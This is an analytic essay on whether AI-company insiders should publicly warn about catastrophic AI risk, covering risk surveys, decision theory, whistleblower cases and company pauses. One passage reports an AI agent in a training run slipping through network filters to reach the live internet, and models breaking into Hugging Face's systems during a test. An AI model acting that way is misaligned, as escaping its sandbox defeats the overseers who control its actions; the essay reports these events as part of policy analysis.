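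Small changes in wording affected the results. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about the same outcome, but only where people's inability to control advanced AI caused it. This narrower event cannot be more likely, yet the group's median estimate was higher, at 10 percent. Grace and colleagues also cite another team's study, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave far lower numbers after seeing examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers' estimates probably vary less than that, but no decision should depend on the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

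Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Such a low rate would matter most if worried people were more likely to reply. The researchers paid participants and limited what they revealed about the subject in the invitation, and only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. So committed campaigners probably did not dominate the sample.

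Critics object to asking researchers for a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the question promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that demanding a number hides how unsure researchers are and how much they differ. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more often.

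These results are compatible with the earlier survey. A researcher may put a 5 percent chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The newer survey also had a lower response rate. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6 percent started it, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4 percent of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites the 4 percent figure when it argues that its own method is stronger.

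The newest expert forecasts date from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The same experts put the chance of a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62 percent by 2050. The institute's post gives no response rate.

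An insider who cites a survey's probability therefore also has to use that survey's definition of the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts, answering in several rounds, rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic within five years under business as usual. The study counted at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so its results are less alarming than they sound next to the other surveys. Multiplying those probabilities by 8 billion lives could overstate the harm by a factor of 8,000 or more.

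The insiders who spoke in public also meant different things. Besides Hubinger's estimate, the table draws on Axios, on The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, on Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and on the notes to an essay by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

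| Speaker | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70%, as reported |
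| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |
| Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "the very near term" | "meaningful risk", with no number |

Only Hubinger and Williams give a time period for their estimates, and Williams's 70 percent is conditional. If regulation or a slowdown is likely, Williams's overall estimate could be much lower. The numbers may also be less precise than they look. Axios observes that inside a company "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, and someone using it that way might also accept 3 percent or 30.

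Some well-informed people give far lower estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of forecasting world events, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The next year, organisers of the tournament brought 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI together for two months of structured discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 0.12 percent among the sceptics and 20 percent, about 170 times as high, among the worried.

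### What an insider should infer from disagreement

When people who know as much as the insider disagree by a factor of 170, the insider has less reason to trust any figure, including their own. Averaging the estimates gives different results depending on the method. The ordinary average of 0.12 and 20 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, which treats "ten times too high" and "ten times too low" as equal errors, is about 1.5 percent. Neither is obviously the right one, and if an insider announced either as the experts' view, the figure would reflect the insider's choice of formula.

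Another response is to defer to whoever forecasts best. The Astral Codex Ten blogger had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, and *The Extinction Tournament* asks whether a forecasting tournament's much lower estimates should change that. Those estimates deserve some weight because superforecasters have a good record. But that record comes from questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. AI researchers know more about the technology but have made poor forecasts of it. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By September 2026, as Nolan mentions, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. The researchers had underestimated how soon machines would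 do advanced mathematics, which is a reason to doubt surveys from 2023 but does not by itself show that the danger is greater than they thought.

An insider hears a biased sample of opinion within a company, and a survey of a Harvard audience shows how strong this kind of bias can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers people gave to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before an event about extinction risk that they had chosen to attend. They averaged 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The wording and date also differed, but much of the gap probably arose because people who already fear AI go to events about it.

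They also apply for jobs on safety teams. Suppose that a team hires only people who think the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. A new member will find that every colleague agrees, but the agreement is no evidence of danger, because they would all agree even if the danger were imaginary. Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned has the same weakness. They may be more concerned because they have seen more, or because the company's early recruits joined out of worry. Among Grace and colleagues' respondents, who mostly had no such reason for choosing their jobs, seniority made little difference to how concerned they were.

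Selection can also push opinion the other way. Some of the most frightened researchers refuse to work for AI companies, or leave, as Coxon did. Those who remain usually own shares and have reason to believe that their work is defensible. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academics became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", when the field was known for promising too much. A professor's silence about extinction may reflect that history more than any view about the risk.

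So an insider should look for opinions that can't be explained by who chose to join. If a colleague joined to run the computer network, thought the talk of extinction was silly and changed their mind after seeing a particular test result, their opinion is stronger evidence than those of ten people who arrived convinced. The same is true of an outside sceptic who becomes less sceptical after examining that result. If nobody changes their mind when the evidence arrives, the group's beliefs probably do not depend on it.

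It also helps to ask which part of an insider's estimate is unusual. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparable, so Hubinger's number would not stand out among them. But most of them had no deadline in mind, and their question included disempowerment, whereas Hubinger's claim covers a short period and leaves disempowerment out. An insider with this view most needs to justify the short period, and knowledge of unreleased systems might help with that.

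An insider gains very little from asking one or even several AI models for a second opinion. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their answers clustered around 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgements, since the models probably reflect published surveys and their training.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

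The usual method under uncertainty is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the products and choosing the act with the highest total. Someone who is unsure of the probability can average the possible values. If 1 percent and 25 percent seem equally credible, *p* is 13 percent.

Averaging *p* and *r* separately can give a badly wrong answer, however, because the two may be connected. Imagine two equally likely situations. In one, companies are cautious, the danger is 1 percent and a warning would remove two millionths of it. In the other, companies are racing, the danger is 25 percent and nobody listens, so *r* is zero. The average *p* is 13 percent and the average *r* is one in a million, and using these averages gives 1,040 expected lives saved. The correct method is to calculate the expected lives saved in each situation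 and then average the results, which gives 80. A high *p* is therefore a weak reason to warn if warnings fail in the situations where the danger is greatest.

A deeper complaint is that under deep uncertainty the insider has no business picking a single number at all. Some decision theorists would have the insider keep the whole range of reasonable probabilities. Let *p* run from 1 to 25 percent and *r* from minus one in ten million to plus one in a million. The expected effect of a warning then runs from 200 additional deaths to 2,000 lives saved, and what the insider should do depends on the rule for handling ranges:

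- A person who acts only when every probability in the range favours it would not speak.
- A permissive rule allows any act that is best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities, so the insider may speak or stay silent.
- Under the rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), a person judges each act by the probabilities that make it look worst. The insider should then stay silent, because the warning might backfire.

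The conclusion changes if the insider can rule out a backfire. Suppose *r* is at least one in ten million. Silence and speaking both look worst when *p* is 25 percent, and at that probability speaking saves at least 200 expected lives. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule then favours speaking whenever the warning does others less harm than 200 deaths would. Of two insiders who are equally pessimistic about AI, the one who is confident that warnings do not backfire should therefore speak, and the one who is unsure should not. Working with ranges shows the insider that finding out whether a warning could backfire is more useful than narrowing *p*.

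People often appeal to precaution instead, roughly the idea that one should not wait for proof before guarding against a grave threat. Taken without limits, it forbids everything, since almost any act *might* lead to disaster, including a warning. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue it in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting where it applies. Following John Rawls, he argues that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when these conditions hold:

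1. the people deciding have no reliable probabilities;
2. they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept; and
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic, which keeps out far-fetched fears.

The first and third conditions clearly hold for a government deciding whether to let companies build superintelligence. The fourth is disputed, although even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is hardly fanciful. The second is the hardest to meet. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what faster progress could bring. A year's delay would meet this condition more easily than a permanent ban.

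The principle helps the individual insider much less, because no option available to one employee guarantees a minimum. Everyone may die whether or not the insider speaks. Comparing only the worst outcomes slightly favors silence, since an insider who gives a warning could lose their job and the catastrophe could still happen. The insider can use Gardiner's conditions to argue that a government should be cautious, but those conditions do not settle whether the insider should be the one to give the warning.

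### Very small chances of very large effects

A well-known problem with maximising expected value is that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh a near-certain loss. In "Pascal's mugging", a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold in 2009, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward, produced by magic. The man is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but he cannot give the promise a probability of exactly zero. However small a probability he gives it, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Someone who always maximises expected value would have to hand over the wallet, which seems absurd.

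People who worry about AI usually answer that their case is different because 5 or 10 percent is not a tiny probability. That is a good answer for a government or company that could remove much of the danger by its own decision, but not for a single insider deciding whether to give one warning. The insider's chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival is *p* times *r*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the warning and *r* is the chance that the warning would prevent it. If *p* is 5 percent and *r* is one in a million, the insider's chance is one in 20 million. If *r* is one in a billion, it is one in 20 billion. However likely the catastrophe may be, an insider who gives up a career at those odds does so for a tiny chance of preventing an enormous harm.

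One solution is to ignore chances below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying in the next 24 hours. By that standard, the insider's chance counts as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), also defends ignoring very small chances, but Monton's own threshold is about one in two quadrillion, far below the insider's chance. We cannot tell from the insider's situation which threshold is better.

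In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the classic reason against any rule of ignoring tiny chances. Suppose that each part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored chances that small would ignore every part. With many parts in many reactors, they would soon have run the risk a million times, and a disaster would be likely. Parfit concluded that we may usually neglect tiny chances, but not when an act may affect very many people or when people run the same chance very many times.

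Both exceptions seem to fit AI insiders. If each of the nearly 1,400 signatures on the July letter removed a millionth of a 5 percent danger, and the effects simply added up, together they would save 560,000 expected lives. All of that would have been lost if every signatory had decided not to sign because their own contribution seemed negligible. But the reactor example is persuasive in large part because small chances become a near-certainty when repeated often enough. The 1,400 signatures together would have only about a one-in-14,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, and that chance comes only once. So Parfit's argument shows that an insider should not treat a small chance as zero, but not that they must value it at its full expected worth.

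Hayden Wilkinson goes further in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), defending the view that a chance of a great good is better than a modest good that is certain, however small the chance, if the great good is large enough. The main argument proceeds by small steps. Saving one life for certain is good, but a one-in-two chance of saving three is arguably better. A one-in-four chance of saving nine seems better again. After 20 such steps, the chance has fallen to about one in a million and the number of lives has risen to nearly 3.5 billion. If each step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from step to step, then this long shot is better than saving one life for certain.

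Someone who rejects that conclusion must say that at some step a modest drop in probability becomes so bad that no increase in the number of lives could make up for it, and any such step looks arbitrary. Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism also have strange consequences. Under some of these alternatives, which act is better can depend on how well things went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Wilkinson does not deny that fanaticism is hard to believe, but argues that rejecting it is no easier.

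Even if Wilkinson is right about which prospect is *better*, the better act may still be more than duty requires if *M* is above 1. The case for speaking also depends on the size of *H*. With 8 billion lives at stake, a positive *r* can still be too small to justify a warning, but *H* is far larger if future people count fully. Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that Earth could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Multiplied by that number, a 5 percent danger and an *r* of one in a billion yield 500,000 expected lives. No ordinary career could outweigh this, so nearly any insider would have to speak if *r* were positive and keep silent if it were negative, even though nobody can measure *r*.

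That is where the case most resembles Pascal's mugging. A voter's chance of deciding an election may be one in 100 million, but it can be estimated from polls and the size of the electorate. An insider has no comparable evidence that a warning would remove a millionth of the danger rather than a billionth. Suppose the insider treats every order of magnitude between those two as equally likely. With *p* at 5 percent, the warning saves about 58 lives on average, but there is an even chance that it saves fewer than 13. The most optimistic guesses about *r* raise the average, and they have the least evidence behind them.

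An insider can avoid some of this by calculating how large *r* would have to be for the warning to do more good than harm. The break-even value is *F* / (*pH*). If the warning does harm equivalent to 20 deaths, and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, an insider who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent needs the warning to remove one part in 80 million of that risk. At 5 percent the figure is one part in 20 million, and at the sceptics' 0.12 percent it is about one in 480,000. Nobody can settle which of the three probabilities is right, but past warnings offer some evidence of whether another could have an effect of that size.

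## How much difference one warning can make

A warning lowers the danger only if people hear and believe it, someone with power at a company or in a government decides differently because of it, and that decision makes a catastrophe less likely. The fraction *r* depends on all of these steps, and at each one it includes only what the warning adds to what is already public. A reader who had feared AI for years before September 2026 therefore does not count as a success for Coxon.

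Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose a warning has a one-in-two chance of reaching officials or executives who would otherwise have missed the message, and a one-in-ten chance of then being believed. Suppose also that their belief changes an important decision one time in a thousand, and that the changed decision removes 1 percent of the danger. Multiplying these gives an *r* of one in 2 million. An insider who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and the warning's harm to others at 20 deaths needs an *r* of only one in 20 million to break even, so this warning is well worth giving. But if the insider has overestimated one of the steps tenfold, the warning only breaks even, and if two, it does more harm than good.

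### How much a listener should learn

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a warning should change a listener's estimate of the risk. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing this warning if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of hearing it if none is. The listener multiplies the odds of catastrophe by that ratio. Someone who starts at 5 percent has odds of 1 to 19. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14 percent.

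The same warning would raise a sceptic's estimate of *p* from 0.12 to 0.36 percent, and a worried person's from 20 to 43 percent. Although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 100. An insider should therefore not expect one warning to settle the argument about *p*, even among reasonable listeners.

A ratio of 3 is too high for a warning that listeners could have predicted. By September 2026, anyone who followed the subject knew from surveys that many AI researchers took the danger seriously. They would expect a few of those researchers to resign and warn about it whether or not the danger was real, so the ratio for one more resignation is close to 1. Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press was more informative, because surveys had not covered it. A hidden test result could be even more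 informative if a safe system would hardly ever produce it.

Listeners also have to consider whether the speaker means it. Some people suspect that talk of extinction is meant to make AI products sound powerful, which both Coxon and Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, denied in posts quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it, because people who don't believe their own warning are less willing to do that than people who do. Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did, while Thomas wrote that he was ready to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, which didn't require him to give up anything.

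Another invented example shows how a penalty for speaking can make a warning stronger evidence. Suppose an insider has a 60 percent chance of fearing a catastrophe if one is coming, and a 20 percent chance if none is. If there is no penalty for posting a warning, half of those who fear a catastrophe post one, as do a tenth of those who don't, because they like the attention. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then 0.34/0.18, or about 1.9, which raises a listener's probability of catastrophe from 5 to 9 percent. If the penalty is so heavy that only people who truly fear a catastrophe will speak, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the listener's probability rises from 5 to 14 percent.

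Once an insider has given up enough to prove sincerity, giving up more, even ten million dollars, doesn't make the warning more likely to be right. The remaining doubt is about how well insiders can recognise a coming catastrophe. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their possessions because they expected Christ to return on 22 October. They were clearly sincere, but they were wrong.

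High personal risk also makes silence hard to interpret. If employees risked nothing by warning the public, people could reasonably take some comfort from their silence. But when a warning may end a career, many worried employees will keep quiet, so the public can learn little about the danger from their silence.

The number of speakers can also mislead a listener. If ten insiders each had separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, their warnings together would have a ratio of 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, and a listener who started at 5 percent should become almost certain of catastrophe. If all ten have read the same internal report, the ratio is still only 3, and the listener should rise only to 14 percent. Most real groups fall between these extremes. For example, if the ten share a report with a ratio of 3, and nine of them have each also seen separate evidence with a ratio of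 1.1, the combined ratio is about 7, which takes the listener to 27 percent.

According to the CNN report that Slashdot quotes, dozens of people in the AI industry publicly supported Coxon. That support gave anyone who had thought him a lone eccentric good reason to reconsider. But people who already knew that many insiders share his fear learned much less from it, unless some supporters had evidence that the others lacked.

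### What earlier whistleblowers achieved

AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, has published the most relevant collection of cases. It reviewed more than 70 cases connected with AI safety and described 22 of them. Six involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous disclosures to journalists. In all six named cases, some change at the company followed.

The collection's six successes out of six do not establish how often warnings work. Among all the cases AIWI reviewed, the success rate could be anywhere from under 9 percent, if none of the others changed anything, to 100 percent, if all of them did. The reviewed cases are also a biased sample of all attempts, because newspapers rarely cover whistleblowers whom everyone ignores. AIWI also has some reason to prefer stories in which something happened, because it wants insiders to have them before deciding whether to speak. It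 drew the stories from public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

"Some change" also covers very different results. Jack Poulson's resignation and public campaign helped end a censored search engine that Google was building for China. After Shane Jones complained that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. AIWI says that testimony by Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Large laws have many causes, and we would need a study of how legislators wrote these two to know how different they would have been without her.

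Most of these people revealed something that outsiders could check, such as a document, a secret project or a product's output. The case closest to Coxon's is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Its clearest result concerned the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, which were also a matter of fact. AIWI credits his case with influencing several pieces of legislation, but says in its fuller account that the direct link to policy is unknown. The six named cases therefore give an insider some reason to think that factual disclosures can change particular products and practices, but they include no clear example of risk testimony slowing AI development.

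### Attention and opinion after September 2026

Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within about ten days, though a view may last only a second and one person can account for several. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69 percent of the 1,277 American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Many people therefore heard the message, although the question was about the companies' calls, not Coxon's.

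To find out whether they changed their minds, we need answers to the same question from before and after. Reuters and Ipsos had asked monthly whether AI was having a negative effect on society, and 39 percent said yes in September, up from 36 percent in August. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the difference between two polls is about 4 points, and the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac had asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. At the end of September, 53 percent said it would, little changed from March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

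Over longer periods, opinion has moved unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026 and finds that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and slipped from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. A three-year comparison can't isolate the effect of one September post, but it does suggest that the same warnings persuaded liberals and not conservatives.

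None of this rules out an effect of one or two percentage points, which would be several million people. But most Americans already wanted more caution. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent thought the pace was too fast. An insider who speaks to win over the public may be helping where help is least needed, since it is harder to turn public opinion into a decision.

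### What the companies did, and why

Dario Amodei responded within about a week of Coxon's resignation with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that independent watchdogs work inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed to the proposal. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports. But Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, dismissed the fears, as did the US president and the Chinese authorities.

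The leaders who agreed with the warnings had mostly been saying similar things already. Amodei's 25 percent estimate dated from 2025. When AI company employees published their open letter in July, OpenAI replied that the world might at some point need to pace the advance of AI, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. A few hours before Coxon posted his thread, and so not because of it, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote of wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

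The same events may have prompted both the warnings and the companies' responses. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by thezvi that was already online in August, describes many people as far more alarmed after they learned of the break-in. If the summer's incidents frightened employees into speaking and executives into acting, the executives might have done much the same had the employees kept quiet.

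This explanation fits OpenAI's training pause well. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said it did this because its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the internet, and that assumption had turned out to be false (Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the statement).

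The pause came at least 12 days after Coxon's warning, but the incident is enough to explain it. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, before Coxon said anything. As Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had just proved insufficient. A second failure of the same kind would worry engineers.

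The warnings may have had some effect, however. OpenAI paused broadly after the September incident, even though it judged that incident less severe than the earlier one. Public alarm may have made it harder to carry on, or the company may have learned from the summer that its controls were weaker than it thought. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, and an insider who credited the warnings with the pause would be guessing.

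Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that the company had acted proactively. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects.

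If Amodei is right that no incident prompted the delay, Anthropic's decision lacks the obvious explanation that OpenAI's has. That makes it more plausible that the warnings influenced the decision, especially as some of them came from Anthropic's own senior staff. But there are other possible causes. A commenter under the same post suggests that Anthropic was less afraid of Chinese competitors than before, and that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work in response to incidents it found in its old test records. The November decision may have continued a change of course that those incidents had begun.

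Amodei's explanation doesn't mention Coxon or pressure from employees. Good evidence of a connection would be a training schedule from early September that still had pretraining starting in November, together with minutes showing that people cited the warnings at the meeting where the schedule was changed. Without evidence like that, we know that the warnings in September came before the delay in November, but very little about what caused the delay.

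Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since a company between training runs could call an ordinary gap a pause. Someone replied that an insider would blow the whistle if it were a sham. If that is right, insiders who are willing to speak make a company's safety promises more believable even when they have nothing to report.

Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay, citing Reuters. This suggests that investors did not see the delay as a great sacrifice, though one morning's prices may reflect many things. A delay that pleases investors is weaker evidence of a company's sincerity than one that costs it money.

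### What a six-week delay is worth

Suppose the warnings did bring about Anthropic's delay. The remaining question is how much the delay reduces the danger. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has a computer model of how AI might speed up AI research, which it can run with and without a given measure to compare when important capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the group's median estimate that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

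A six-week pause causes a delay of just two or three days because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, with help from existing models, and can apply what they learn when they train the next one. The forecasting model behind this estimate gives larger effects for a different measure that Amodei proposed, a waiting period before a company may use a new AI model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

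| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI does nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

All of these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts about a process that has never happened, and the estimates for the 14-day wait assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate, so he has reason to find a six-week delay inadequate. But he praises the 14-day wait, which a critic set on belittling Anthropic would probably not have done.

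Even a delay of two or three days could matter a great deal. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that a year's delay would remove a tenth of the danger, and that shorter delays help in proportion. A delay of two and a half days would then remove about 0.07 percent of it. If there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that Anthropic would not have delayed without Coxon's warning, the warning's *r* through this route alone is about one in 1.5 million. With *p* at 5 percent, the warning would save about 270 lives in expectation.

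The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and the assumption about a year's delay is hardly better. If a pause by one company only lets a less careful rival overtake it, the saving could be negative. Counting days also leaves out part of the delay's purpose. Better security might stop someone from stealing the next model, and better alignment might make it easier to control, either of which would lower the danger without postponing anything. The work of the 100 or so reassigned employees could easily matter more than the two or three days.

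### Replacement employees and repeated warnings

If one researcher refuses to build a dangerous system, the company can hire another who will, so resigning may do little to slow the work. It may even add to the danger if the replacement is less careful. But hiring someone to take over Coxon's training runs doesn't undo his warning to the public. Hubinger and Marks spoke without resigning, so they could keep arguing for caution inside the company.

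Warnings are replaceable too. So many people in the industry shared Coxon's fears in 2026 that if he had kept quiet, someone else would probably have written a similar thread before long. In that case he gets credit only for the difference between his warning and the one that would have replaced it, which may be a few weeks or a little extra credibility. This could shrink *r* a great deal, though less if time is short. A researcher who had recently left a top AI company told CNN that self-improving AI would weaken employees' bargaining power, because companies could replace many of them with models. So a warning from staff whom the company still needs may count for more than the same warning a year later.

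It is also fair to object that another warning might be pointless because the public has already been told. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites this poll and observes that the same people carry on using AI as before. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project publicly called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The employees' letter came out the same month.

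The best reply is that a government may do nothing until the pressure on it passes some threshold, so the next warning could have a large effect even if many earlier ones had none. Suppose there is an even chance that no number of warnings would ever make a government act. Otherwise, it acts after a certain number of warnings, which is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. At the start, the chance that the next warning brings action is one in 2,000. After 400 warnings and no action, the chance that a threshold exists has fallen from 50 to 37.5 percent. But any threshold must now be one of the 600 remaining numbers, and the overall chance that the next warning brings action has risen to one in 1,600.

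If government action would then remove 1 percent of the danger, the next warning has an *r* of one in 160,000. That is far above the one in 20 million an insider needs to break even when *p* is 5 percent, so the warning may be worth giving even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

The rise from one in 2,000 to one in 1,600 depends on the assumption that the threshold is equally likely to be any number up to 1,000. If it is just as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 10,000, each failed warning lowers the next one's chance of success for a long time. The example also assumes that officials give every warning the same weight. They may well discount the five-hundredth statement from people who have all read the same forecasts, just as a careful listener would count ten insiders relying on one report as little more than one.

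## What speaking costs the insider

A warning harms the insider who gives it even if nobody acts on it. The harm, *C*, can include legal fees and the loss of salary, shares, future jobs, the right to stay in the country, health, friendships and family life. *C* is the difference between how the insider fares after speaking and how they would have fared after keeping quiet, so it excludes losses that would have happened anyway.

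### Certain and possible losses

Resigning turns several possible losses into certain ones. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest over time, so employees own them outright only if they stay until a set date. When Coxon resigned, he knew he was giving up the shares due to vest two months later. Hubinger and Marks, who spoke without resigning, gave up nothing that day but risked being dismissed by Anthropic.

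| Cost | If the insider resigns and speaks | If the insider speaks and stays |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Certain to stop, though a new job may replace it | Stops only after a dismissal |
| Unvested shares | Normally certain to go | Go only after a dismissal |
| Vested shares | Normally safe, unless a contract lets the company take them back | The same |
| Legal fees | A modest bill for advice is likely, and a large one for a lawsuit is possible | The same |
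| Future employment | Other employers may refuse to hire the insider | The same, and promotions may stop |
| Immigration status | Certain to need a new basis if the visa depends on the job | At risk only after a dismissal |
| Health | Stress is likely and serious illness possible | The same |
| Friendships and family | Strain is possible | The same, with colleagues the insider still sees every day |

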